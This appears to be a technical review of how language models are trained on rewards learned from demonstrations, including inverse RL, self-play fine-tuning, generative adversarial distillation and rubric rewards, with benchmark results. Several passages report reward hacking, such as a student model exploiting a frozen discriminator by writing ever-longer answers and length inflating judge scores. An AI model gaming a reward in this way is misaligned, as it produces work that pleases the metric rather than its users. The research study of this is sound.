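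That can still be worthwhile, because the SFT policy produces some answers in the initial model's old style, and the reward filters them out. These answers remain because SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence from the demonstrator to the policy. This penalizes the policy heavily for giving a demonstration a low probability, but only lightly for also spreading probability over answers that no demonstrator would write. Sun and van der Schaar see this as the reason for the large gains on Helpful, where good answers vary more and SFT alone fell short of GPT-4.

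Their theory, however, started from the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes the policy for writing what the demonstrator wouldn't. Estimating that divergence requires a discriminator between demonstrations and the policy's answers. Replacing the demonstrations with SFT answers breaks the derivation, so only the heterogeneity argument and the experiments support the new pairing. Sun and van der Schaar restated the method in their survey with demonstrations and left out the replacement.

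### What later work confirmed and changed

The log-ratio reward has since worked in reinforcement learning on larger models. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each SFT policy further on a nearly identical reward. They replaced the initial model in the formula with a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT, and they credited each token with the reward from that token onward instead of giving the whole answer one score. The resulting policies won 55% to 67% of comparisons with plain SFT on three test sets, with GPT-4o as judge and ties counted as half a win.

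Both changes seem to matter. Performance was best with the halfway checkpoint as the baseline and fell when the baseline came from earlier or later in SFT. Sun and van der Schaar used the initial model, the earliest possible baseline. Li and colleagues suggest that an early baseline inflates the rewards and makes them noisier, while a late one leaves too little difference to learn from. Giving the same reward once per answer still helped three of the models, but the fourth, Mistral 7B, won fewer than half its comparisons with SFT on each of the three test sets. Good results with best-of-N therefore don't guarantee good results in reinforcement learning, at least when the reward is one score per answer.

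Inverse-RLignment also gives an example in which the ratio tracks correctness. Changing a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a solution to a problem about overtime pay lowered the reward for the wrong digit but hardly changed the rewards for most of the other tokens. But this is a single example, and the paper doesn't compare its method with a preference-trained reward model.

Other evidence concerns labelling pairs of model-written answers by their source. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the winning answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the losing answer from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data relied on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. The winning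 answers came from a model no stronger than the one being trained, so the trained model must have learned from the difference between the two sources. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar effect for mathematical reasoning, where DPO on pairs from a weaker model improved a policy that SFT on the same model's answers made worse.

Geng and colleagues also showed that such training moves a model in the direction of the difference between winner and loser, even when both fall below the model's own average. They took a Llama model that used 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which the winner had three and the loser two. The model then wrote 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they swapped winners and losers, the number fell to 1.1.

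Most later work on demonstration-derived rewards returns to using demonstrations as the good examples. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026), an overview, describes a reward that learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers while the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, also compare demonstrations with the policy's answers, but they give the discriminator only a small set of features that leaves out most signs of authorship.

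## Iterated reward learning on summaries and chat, compared with self-play fine-tuning

Sun and van der Schaar kept demonstrations out of the reward model's training pairs because a classifier could learn to recognize GPT-4's writing. *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, which Siliang Zeng and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and Amazon posted in March 2025, uses demonstrations as the winning answers and replaces the losing answers as the policy improves. Zeng and colleagues compare their method with self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which uses the same kind of pairs but has no separate reward model. On a public test of reward models, their learned reward averaged 69.8% accuracy, while the reward implied by a SPIN-trained policy averaged 38.9%, which is worse than guessing.

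### The reward whose best policy writes the demonstrations

The method starts from two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which finds the best policy for a given reward. The outer problem looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable:

maximize over r: E_demonstrations[ log π_r(y | x) ],

where π_r is the policy that maximizes E[ r(x, y) ] − KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

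The KL penalty has a weight of one here, so the best policy is π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x), and its logarithm is log π_ref + r − log Z. Raising a demonstration's score makes the demonstration more probable, but raising every score equally changes nothing, because Z grows to match. Differentiating with respect to the reward model's parameters gives

gradient = E_demonstrations[ ∇r(x, y) ] − E_π_r[ ∇r(x, y′) ].

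Each step raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers the scores of answers that the current best policy writes. In the earlier example, the demonstrator writes A 80% of the time and the reference model writes it 20% of the time. With a flat reward, the gradient for A's score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the score rises. When A's score is 2.77 higher than B's, the best policy also writes A 80% of the time, and the gradient is zero. The solution is again a log density ratio, this time with the reference model in the denominator.

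With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best policy is therefore the demonstrator's distribution, which is also SFT's target. Any advantage over SFT must come from how the methods behave with limited data and imperfect networks. SFT adjusts the probability of each token, while the two-level method reweights whole answers from the reference model by their scores, and the two methods may generalize differently.

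*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, an earlier paper that Zeng co-wrote, illustrates one possible difference with three answers that are equally likely under the reference model, of which only the third is demonstrated. SFT gives the third answer a probability of 1, whereas the two-level method, with rewards limited to between 0 and R, gives it e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)). If R/β is 2, that is 79%, and the other answers keep about 11% each. The difference in this example comes entirely from the limit on the reward, and at R/β = 10 the third answer gets 99.99%.

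Zeng and colleagues also bound the error from using a finite number of demonstrations. For any fixed reward, the bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of that number. But training uses the demonstrations to choose the reward, so the bound doesn't rule out a reward that overfits them.

### Replacing the gradient with a Bradley–Terry loss

Following this gradient exactly would mean solving the reinforcement-learning problem again after every small change to the reward. The practical algorithm alternates between longer stages:

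1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Let the policy answer the prompts, and pair each answer with the demonstration for the same prompt.
3. Train the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, with the demonstration as the winner.

The third stage replaces the derived gradient with the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss. Zeng and colleagues justify this by noting that both gradients widen the score gap between demonstrations and policy outputs. The two point in the same direction for a single pair, but the derived gradient weights every pair equally, so if the policy stayed fixed, it would push the scores apart without end. With the Bradley–Terry loss, pairs that are already far apart have almost no effect, which makes it safe to train the reward model for a full pass through the data before updating the policy.

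The derived gradient and the Bradley–Terry loss can also lead to different final results. Once the policy in the two-answer example reaches the demonstrator's 80%, the derived gradient is zero and the reward gap stays at 2.77. Refitting with the Bradley–Terry loss on fresh pairs would shrink the gap to zero. The written algorithm computes each new policy from the original reference model, so with perfect training a flat reward would return the policy to 20%, and the next round would start over. Zeng and colleagues avoided this in their chat experiment by continuing from the previous round's policy, which a flat reward would leave unchanged. They also stopped after two rounds, so their results give little evidence of where the procedure would end up.

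The summarization experiment also departs from the theory by using a KL penalty weight of 0.05 instead of 1. Fully optimizing that objective with reinforcement learning would raise the density ratio to the twentieth power and move the policy far past the demonstrator. Real runs stop long before that point, so the result depends on the amount of training as much as on the formula.

### Self-play fine-tuning

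Self-play fine-tuning predates iterated reward learning. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) described it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* as a game between two versions of one model. The older version generates answers meant to pass for demonstrations, and the newer one learns to tell them apart from the real ones. After each round, the newer version generates the answers for the next one.

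The newer version's reward for an answer is computed from how much more probable the answer has become since the last round, rather than output as a score. It equals λ log [π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)], where π_t is the older version. The training loss is then the same as DPO's, with the demonstration as the preferred answer, the older version's answer as the rejected one, and the older version as the reference. Chen and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained round produces π_t (p/π_t)^(1/λ), where p is the demonstrator's distribution. A policy trained on a frozen density-ratio reward has the same formula, with β in place of λ. The process can stop only when the model matches the demonstrator, so they acknowledge that the demonstrations limit what it can learn.

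Despite its name, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) relied on a stronger teacher in these experiments. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT on them. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 of the prompts raised the student's average on six standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round contributed 2.7 points and the second 1.3. Training longer within the first round couldn't match the gain from a second, which supports refreshing the negative samples. After two rounds, the model also scored above one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

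One example shows what such training might teach. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model gave exact percentages that it had probably made up. The demonstration said that current data wasn't available and named buses as the usual choice. After one round of training, the model also disclaimed knowledge of the latest figures and gave none. It may have learned not to invent numbers, or it may have picked up a stock phrase of OpenAI's models, since either would lower the training loss.

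### How the two methods are related

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* connects SPIN to the two-level problem. With DPO's expression for the reward, the policy's own parameters can stand in for the reward model, and the gradient becomes

E_demonstrations[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] − E_π[ ∇ log π(y′ | x) ].

The formula's second term, which appears to push down the model's own answers, averages to exactly zero when those answers come from the current policy, because a policy's probabilities always add up to one and can't all rise together. This leaves only the SFT gradient. An implicit method can therefore differ from SFT only where it departs from the derivation. The practical version does so in two ways. It reuses answers from an older copy of the policy, and it weights pairs unequally, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

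SPIN is the special case that generates new answers once per round. The paper tested more frequent generation on the same 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues used. Two rounds of SPIN raised the model's benchmark average from 59.48 to 61.02. With the same amount of training, generating answers five times as often reached 61.03, and generating them eight times as often reached only 60.25. More frequent generation seems to matter little at this scale.

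The same paper also tried an explicit reward model, with 1 billion parameters, alongside a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The policy scored higher than after SFT, but the method needs memory for two models and about twice the training time of SFT, plus time to generate answers. The test still depended on preference labels, because the paper used a public reward model trained to reflect human preferences both to select the 10,000 best demonstrations and to score the results. The paper also trained its own reward model only once, so *From Demonstrations to Rewards* was the first of the two papers to implement the full alternating version.

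### Summaries from a preference-trained demonstrator

Zeng and colleagues first tested the alternating method on TL;DR, a dataset of posts to summarize. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 10,000 summaries as demonstrations. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on these summaries with SFT, then ran several rounds of reward training and reinforcement learning.

A GPT-4 judge preferred the small model's summaries to the demonstrator's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after the iterated training. If ties are rare, a perfect imitator would win about half the time, so the iterated training closed roughly a third of the gap left after SFT. The reward model also agreed more often with human labels on TL;DR summaries as the rounds went on, although it had never trained on any of those labels. This is better evidence than the win rate that demonstrations can teach a reward,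 because the labels compare summaries that need not come from the demonstrator or the student.

The demonstrator had learned from human preference labels, though, through the standard pipeline of a reward model and reinforcement learning. Its summaries therefore already reflected what people had preferred, and a reward model that favored them could recover some of those preferences indirectly. The experiment shows that a small model can gain the effects of preference training without using the labels, but not that human-written demonstrations would work as well. The two Pythia models also share an architecture and pretraining data, which reduces the irrelevant differences in style that concerned Sun and van der Schaar.

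### Rewards and policies trained on UltraChat

The chat experiment used a more distant demonstrator, with demonstrations taken from UltraChat. Both the policy and the reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through SFT. Zeng and colleagues ran two rounds of their method and two of SPIN, then tested the rewards on RewardBench. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would get about 50% right.

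| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 26.8 | 43.8 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Learned reward, round 1 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Learned reward, round 2 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

Most of the learned reward's gain came in the first round and in the Chat category, where accuracy more than doubled. The second round improved accuracy on reasoning and on Chat Hard, where the worse answers look good at first sight, but lowered it by almost four points on Chat. The average of 69.8 is still well below the scores of current preference-trained reward models.

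Safety accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, so the final reward model chose between safe and unsafe answers at about chance level. The starting model had not been trained as a judge, and its 62.2% may reflect luck or an accidental bias more than any understanding of safety. Even so, training on 7-billion-parameter policy outputs and UltraChat dialogues taught the reward model nothing useful about safety. Ordinary conversations probably contain few dangerous requests, and a reward model can't learn when to refuse from demonstrations that contain few refusals. DR-IRL, a later method, trains its rewards on safety demonstrations.

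On MT-Bench, where a strong model grades answers to two-turn questions out of 10, the start model scored 5.37. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 6.60 after two rounds. The SPIN policy scored 6.16 after its first round but fell to 3.29 after its second. A developer would have kept the first SPIN policy, so the fairer comparison is 6.60 against 6.16. On the six standard benchmarks, the second SPIN policy averaged 59.8, almost level with the start model's 60.0, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics had dropped from 39.9% to 24.8%. The policy trained on the learned reward averaged 62.8, without the drop in mathematics.

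These results don't isolate the effect of having a separate reward model. To train their policy, Zeng and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and applied DPO to that pair. SPIN uses the model's own answer only as the rejected answer, so it never learns from the model's best attempts. Some of the advantage may come from the extra sampling, which a separate reward model makes possible but which takes much more compute. SPIN also doesn't always collapse. Chen and colleagues reported that it raised the MT-Bench score of a very similar starting model from 5.94 to 6.78.

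### Why self-play can become unstable

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found, in *SPACE*, that SPIN's benchmark average peaked at the second iteration and then fell. They attribute the decline to SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between the rewards for the demonstration and the model's answer. If the answer is identical to the demonstration, the gap is zero whatever the parameters are, so the loss stays at log 2 and the pair contributes no gradient.

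That is an extreme case. When the model matches the demonstrator's distribution, its answer to a given prompt will still usually differ from the demonstration. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest at that point if the model does not change, but they assume unlimited data. With 50,000 prompts and several passes over them, the model can keep lowering its loss by memorizing chance differences between individual answers, and in each round there is less real signal to outweigh those differences.

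Wang and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with a classifier loss that treats each answer separately. For identical answers with a reward of s, the loss is −log σ(s) − log σ(−s), which is lowest at s = 0, so minimizing it holds the model in place. With this change, training on 50,000 demonstrations gave better results than SFT on 200,000. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) instead adds comparisons with answers from earlier in training, which still provide a signal when the gap between the demonstrations and the model's current answers has closed.

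Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different diagnosis in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. They show that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning with no limit on the size of the reward. Some of the model's answers are at least as good as the demonstrations they are paired with, and an unlimited reward can overfit these misleading pairs. They add a penalty on squared rewards, with weight c, which keeps the ideal reward between −1/c and 1/c. If p and q are an answer's probabilities under the demonstrator and the policy, that reward is (p − q) / (c(p + q)). A phrase 100 times as common in demonstrations as in the policy's answers then gets a reward of 0.98/c, only slightly more than the 0.82/c for a phrase 10 times as common, although its log density ratio is twice as large. This should also limit how far rare quirks can spread.

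### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

Instability explains why a SPIN policy may get worse, but not why its reward would evaluate responses poorly even after the successful first round. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used preference data to compare explicit and implicit rewards that had the same starting model, training pairs and loss.

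An explicit reward model converts the whole answer into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and computes the score from those numbers. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a training step that raises the score of "I agree with this" will usually also raise the score of "That matches my view". An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Because the possible tokens at each position share a fixed total probability, making "I" more likely as the first word makes "That" less likely, so the same training step can lower the reward of the paraphrase.

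Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They trained explicit and implicit rewards to prefer four hand-written agreeing answers to four disagreeing ones, and both learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards still made no mistakes, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, almost always ranking the disagreeing answer higher.

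The difference was smaller with realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference-labeled answers, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters averaged 75.2% on new examples with explicit rewards and 64.6% with implicit ones. On paraphrased or translated answers, the averages were 66.5% and 60.2%. But on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject, implicit rewards did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%.

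The study also tested a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers before it can judge them. In one task the models had to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified 99.3% of them correctly in new networks, slightly more than the explicit reward, although the same model couldn't produce a single correct route.

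Results on other benchmarks are consistent with a general disadvantage for implicit rewards. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to different tastes, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scores 55.4%, while explicit reward models of about the same size score between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models were trained on different data, so this is weaker evidence than Razin and colleagues' matched comparison.

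Reliance on wording is probably an even bigger problem for SPIN than for DPO on preference labels, because SPIN's preferred responses all come from one demonstrator with its own vocabulary. The below-chance scores in Chat look like the reversal in the paraphrase test, but the Reasoning scores don't fit this explanation. RewardBench's Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code, where Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did better than explicit ones, yet SPIN's reward scored below 30% and the explicit one above 80%. Something besides reliance on wording must have lowered SPIN's score. One possible cause is length. An implicit reward adds up a log ratio for every token, so if training makes most tokens slightly less probable, longer answers lose more. Training an explicit and an implicit reward on identical demonstration pairs and comparing them on answers of equal length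 would help separate the two causes.

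## Generative adversarial distillation: retraining the reward model as the student changes

In their chat experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained the reward model in two rounds. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Ye and colleagues introduced at Microsoft Research in November 2025, updates it after every batch of policy outputs, about 1,600 times in a run. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student (here the policy), on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose token probabilities are not public, so the student could learn only from its written answers. GAD produced modestly better students than SFT on the same answers. When the team froze the reward model, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps.

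### How a training run proceeds

The team took about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-5-Chat answer each one. These answers are the demonstrations. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output layer, the scoring head, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of an answer into a single number. Training then has four parts:

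1. For 10 steps, only the discriminator trains. It learns to score each demonstration above the student's answer to the same prompt.
2. For the rest of the first pass through the data, the student trains on the demonstrations with SFT, while the discriminator keeps training on the student's latest answers. This is the joint warm-up.
3. In the next two passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.
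4. After each of these policy updates, the discriminator trains on the new answers, and the cycle returns to part 3.

The discriminator's loss for one prompt is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the eight answers, all paired with the same demonstration:

loss = −(1/8) Σ log σ( D(demonstration) − D(answer i) ).

Training also includes a KL penalty, but its weight is only 0.001. An answer that is a thousand times as probable under the student as under the reference model is penalized by 0.001 × ln 1000, or about 0.007, whereas GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to keep the student from optimizing a faulty reward.

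### Results against supervised fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues trained five students that could already follow instructions. For each test prompt, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer and then graded both the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o. The table gives scores on held-out LMSYS prompts and averages over three other test sets (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna), whose prompts come from different sources than the training data.

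| Student | LMSYS: start | SFT | GAD | Other sets: start | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat SFT everywhere, but by small margins. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the LMSYS score rose from 49.2 with SFT to 50.8 with GAD. If GPT-4o gave its own reference an 8, the student's grade would have risen from about 7.7 to 8.3. The advantage is more consistent on the other test sets, where SFT barely improved the smaller Qwen models and made the largest one slightly worse. Human raters also judged three of the students on LMSYS prompts. In almost every comparison with the starting model or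 the SFT model, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

SFT seems to copy more of the teacher's wording. The 14-billion-parameter SFT student shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but it scored lower.

Some of GAD's lead may come from length. On LMSYS prompts, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 345 tokens per answer before training, 320 after SFT and 414 after GAD, compared with the teacher's 329. Judge models tend to score longer answers higher, and the grading instructions explicitly mention level of detail. On the three other test sets, the teacher averaged 49.8, below two of the students that GAD had trained to imitate it, so the score must reward something besides resemblance to GPT-5-Chat.

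Two later teams re-ran GAD as a baseline for their own improved versions. Ma and colleagues trained each method three times on the demonstrations that Ye and colleagues had released, and scored the results with three judge models. Averaged over four test sets, GAD's lead over SFT was 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, depending on the judge, and between 1.1 and 2.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, trained four students with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GPT-5-Chat's answers. GAD beat SFT in 14 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and both exceptions involved the smallest Llama model. All three sets of results are consistent with a real but modest advantage for GAD.

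### What happens when the reward is frozen

To test whether updating the discriminator matters, Ye and colleagues trained a student with one pass of SFT, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They froze this discriminator and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator was updated as usual, answer length stayed stable throughout training.

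A frozen discriminator is reliable only for answers like those it trained on. Suppose the teacher and the SFT student each ramble in 0.1% of their answers. The density ratio for rambling is then 1, so the ideal reward neither favours nor penalizes it. But the discriminator has few rambling answers to learn this from. For example, if it has learned from ordinary answers that more detail indicates GPT-5-Chat, it may give rambling answers high scores. The student then rambles more, and the scores stay high because the discriminator is not retrained.

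If the discriminator keeps training, the rambling answers soon appear among its negative samples. Once 20% of the student's answers ramble, the density ratio is 0.001/0.2, and its logarithm is −5.3. The ideal reward is now strongly negative, and the discriminator has plenty of examples to learn it from. It doesn't need labels marking rambling as bad, because it only has to learn that the teacher rarely rambles.

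If the discriminator were perfect, a small policy update that raised the average score of the student's outputs would reduce the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, whereas SFT reduces the forward KL divergence. Ye and colleagues illustrated the difference with a toy teacher whose outputs formed several clusters and a student that could represent only one. SFT spread the student's probability across all the clusters, while GAD concentrated it on outputs the student could reproduce well.

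Refitting doesn't fully remove the problem. GAD's answers were still about a quarter longer than the teacher's for the 7-billion-parameter student, although the discriminator could in principle have learned to penalize the excess. Ye and colleagues reported the saved copy of each student with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths, so some of the other copies may have had a larger excess. Length is also a shortcut in PARED, a later method that builds its reward from named features. The students also remained distinguishable from the teacher. In Ma and colleagues' re-run, the discriminator still identified the demonstration correctly in 89% of fresh pairs on average, though its accuracy sometimes dipped below chance, which they tried to prevent by reusing older negatives.

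The frozen-reward test also doesn't show how much refitting is necessary, because it compares constant updates with none, under a very weak KL penalty. *Distillation without the dark*, a February 2026 report from Baseten, a company that sells computing for AI models, suggests that much lighter updates may be enough. Baseten trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on about 20,000 answers from GPT-5.2. After the warm-up, it updated only the discriminator's scoring head, and answer length stayed stable for 2,400 steps. However, Baseten had also capped the student's answer length during the warm-up, and it didn't test the two changes separately.

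### Can a fixed set of bad examples work as well?

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a student on fixed negative samples without a separate reward model, so there is no frozen reward for the student to exploit. It first fine-tunes the student on GPT-5-Chat's answers, then applies DPO with those answers as winners and the original student's answers, generated once before training, as losers. The students matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the LMSYS score was 51.5 against GAD's 50.8, and training took about 4 hours instead of 40 on eight GPUs.

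When the team replaced the losing answers partway through training with new ones from the improved student, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they made the switch. They argue that the student's new answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the student learned less from comparing the two. They expect the same problem to affect their original method when the student is large enough to rival its teacher.

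These results limit what the frozen-reward experiment can show. Reinforcement learning searches for new answers that a reward model overrates, so it needs a reward that stays accurate as the student changes. DPO avoids this search because the student trains on existing texts. However, the comparison is weaker than a direct trial because the GAD scores come from Ye and colleagues' paper, not from a new run under the same conditions.

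### Warm-up and the balance between the networks

The warm-up gives the student and the discriminator a reasonable starting point for each other. Ye and colleagues tested each half of the warm-up on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | LMSYS | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD with the full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
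| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Skipping the student's warm-up made its answers too easy for the discriminator to tell from the demonstrations. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up did more harm and left the student slightly worse than one trained with SFT alone. A fairly capable student was then learning from a discriminator that hadn't yet learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

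A larger discriminator didn't help either. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the smaller student's LMSYS score from 48.9 to 47.8. A 14-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 50.5.

### Why the loss function matters

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.9 on LMSYS when trained with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with the classifier loss, although both losses have the same ideal solution. The gap was wider on the other test sets, where the student scored 47.9 with the pairwise loss and 46.4 with the classifier loss, barely above the 46.2 from SFT.

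Research on image generators offers one possible explanation. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) proposed judging whether a real image looks more realistic than a generated one, instead of judging each image separately, and reported more stable training. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a discriminator that judges images separately can end up with a single boundary between real and generated ones. The generator then only needs to move its images just past that boundary, even if they all look alike. Comparing real and generated images in pairs keeps a boundary near each real image.

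Huang and colleagues tested this on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. With the same stabilizing penalties, a generator produced all 1,000 kinds when trained with the pairwise loss and 693 when trained with the ordinary loss. They also proved that training with the pairwise loss doesn't always converge without such penalties, which GAD's discriminator loss lacks. Their explanation may carry over to language models, but no experiment with GAD has tested it directly.

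Another weakness of the pairwise loss, which matters for GRPO, is that it trains the discriminator to score the demonstration above the student's answers but not to rank those answers. Suppose the demonstration scores 2. If two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. If they score 1 and −1, their average score is the same but the loss rises to 0.18. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given demonstration score and average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. The ideal reward still ranks them, because features that are more common in demonstrations than in student answers across many prompts raise the score. With one demonstration per prompt, however, this ranking has to come from patterns the discriminator learned on other prompts.

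In Cui and colleagues' re-run, about 8.5% of groups had nearly identical scores throughout training. GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain in these groups, including random ones. The team added a term to the discriminator's loss that spreads out the scores within each group, and it also enlarged the bigger gaps before GRPO used them. Together, the changes raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's LMSYS score from 48.4 to 50.2. They also raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score while shortening its average answer from 396 tokens to 336, close to the teacher's 329.

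### Turning teacher answers into rubrics

A discriminator scores an answer without identifying what is wrong with it. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang et al., May 2026) proposes replacing the discriminator with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. For each prompt, GPT-5.2 compares four teacher answers with eight student answers, then writes 4 to 12 criteria that the teacher's answers tend to meet and the student's don't. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 then checks every student answer against the criteria without seeing the teacher's answers, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. GRPO trains the student on these rewards.

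One example concerns whether n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 can be divisible by 2024. The first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the expression is odd and the answer is no. The rubric had five criteria with a total weight of 22. In one answer, the student factored the expression correctly and reasoned coherently but missed the parity argument, earning 17 points for a reward of 0.77. In another, the student made up a derivation and guessed 337, earning 5 points for stating a final answer, for a reward of 0.23. When a judge model gave each answer a single overall grade instead, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55.

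Hong and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics, science and medicine, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test when the student answers without reasoning at length first.

| Training | AIME 2024 | HMMT, November 2025 | GPQA science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
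| GAD | 27.5 | 14.1 | 36.0 |
| Single grade from GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 36.3 |
| Rubrics | 65.0 | 41.7 | 36.5 |

The advantage of rubrics over GAD is large in mathematics but small in science. It also shrinks when the student reasons before answering. In that mode, the starting model already solved 70.4% of the AIME problems, GAD raised this to 70.7%, and rubrics raised it to 75.4%.

Most of the rubric method's advantage in mathematics comes from having a strong model check the student's work, since a single overall grade from GPT-5.2 worked nearly as well as a rubric. GAD needs the teacher only once, to write the demonstrations, while the rubric method calls it throughout training, at an estimated total cost of about $1,500. The rubric method doesn't need preference labels, but it learns from a model's judgment of every answer as well as from demonstrations.

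The data also favoured the rubric method, because Hong and colleagues trained on problems with checkable answers, whereas Ye and colleagues developed GAD for open-ended chat. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator stopped providing useful distinctions because the student's direct answers were so different from the teacher's that they were easy to tell apart. They leave open-ended tasks, where criteria are harder to check, to future work.

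Their analysis also shows why resemblance to a teacher can be a poor reward in mathematics. Using an open teacher whose probabilities they could read, they measured how often each reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. On answers from students trained with rubrics, the rubric reward did so 90% of the time, while the teacher's average log-probability per token did so only 35% of the time, worse than chance. On the untrained student's answers, the teacher's log-probability ranked the correct answer higher 66% of the time. It was therefore moderately useful at first, but became misleading as the student found correct solutions that the teacher was less likely to write.

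Rubrics based on demonstrations can have a version of this problem. The student reached 65.0% on AIME with four teacher answers per prompt but only 47.1% with one, well below the 60.8% it reached with rubrics that GPT-5.2 wrote from the prompt alone. Hong and colleagues suggest that criteria based on one solution can penalize other valid methods, while several solutions make it easier to see what good answers have in common.

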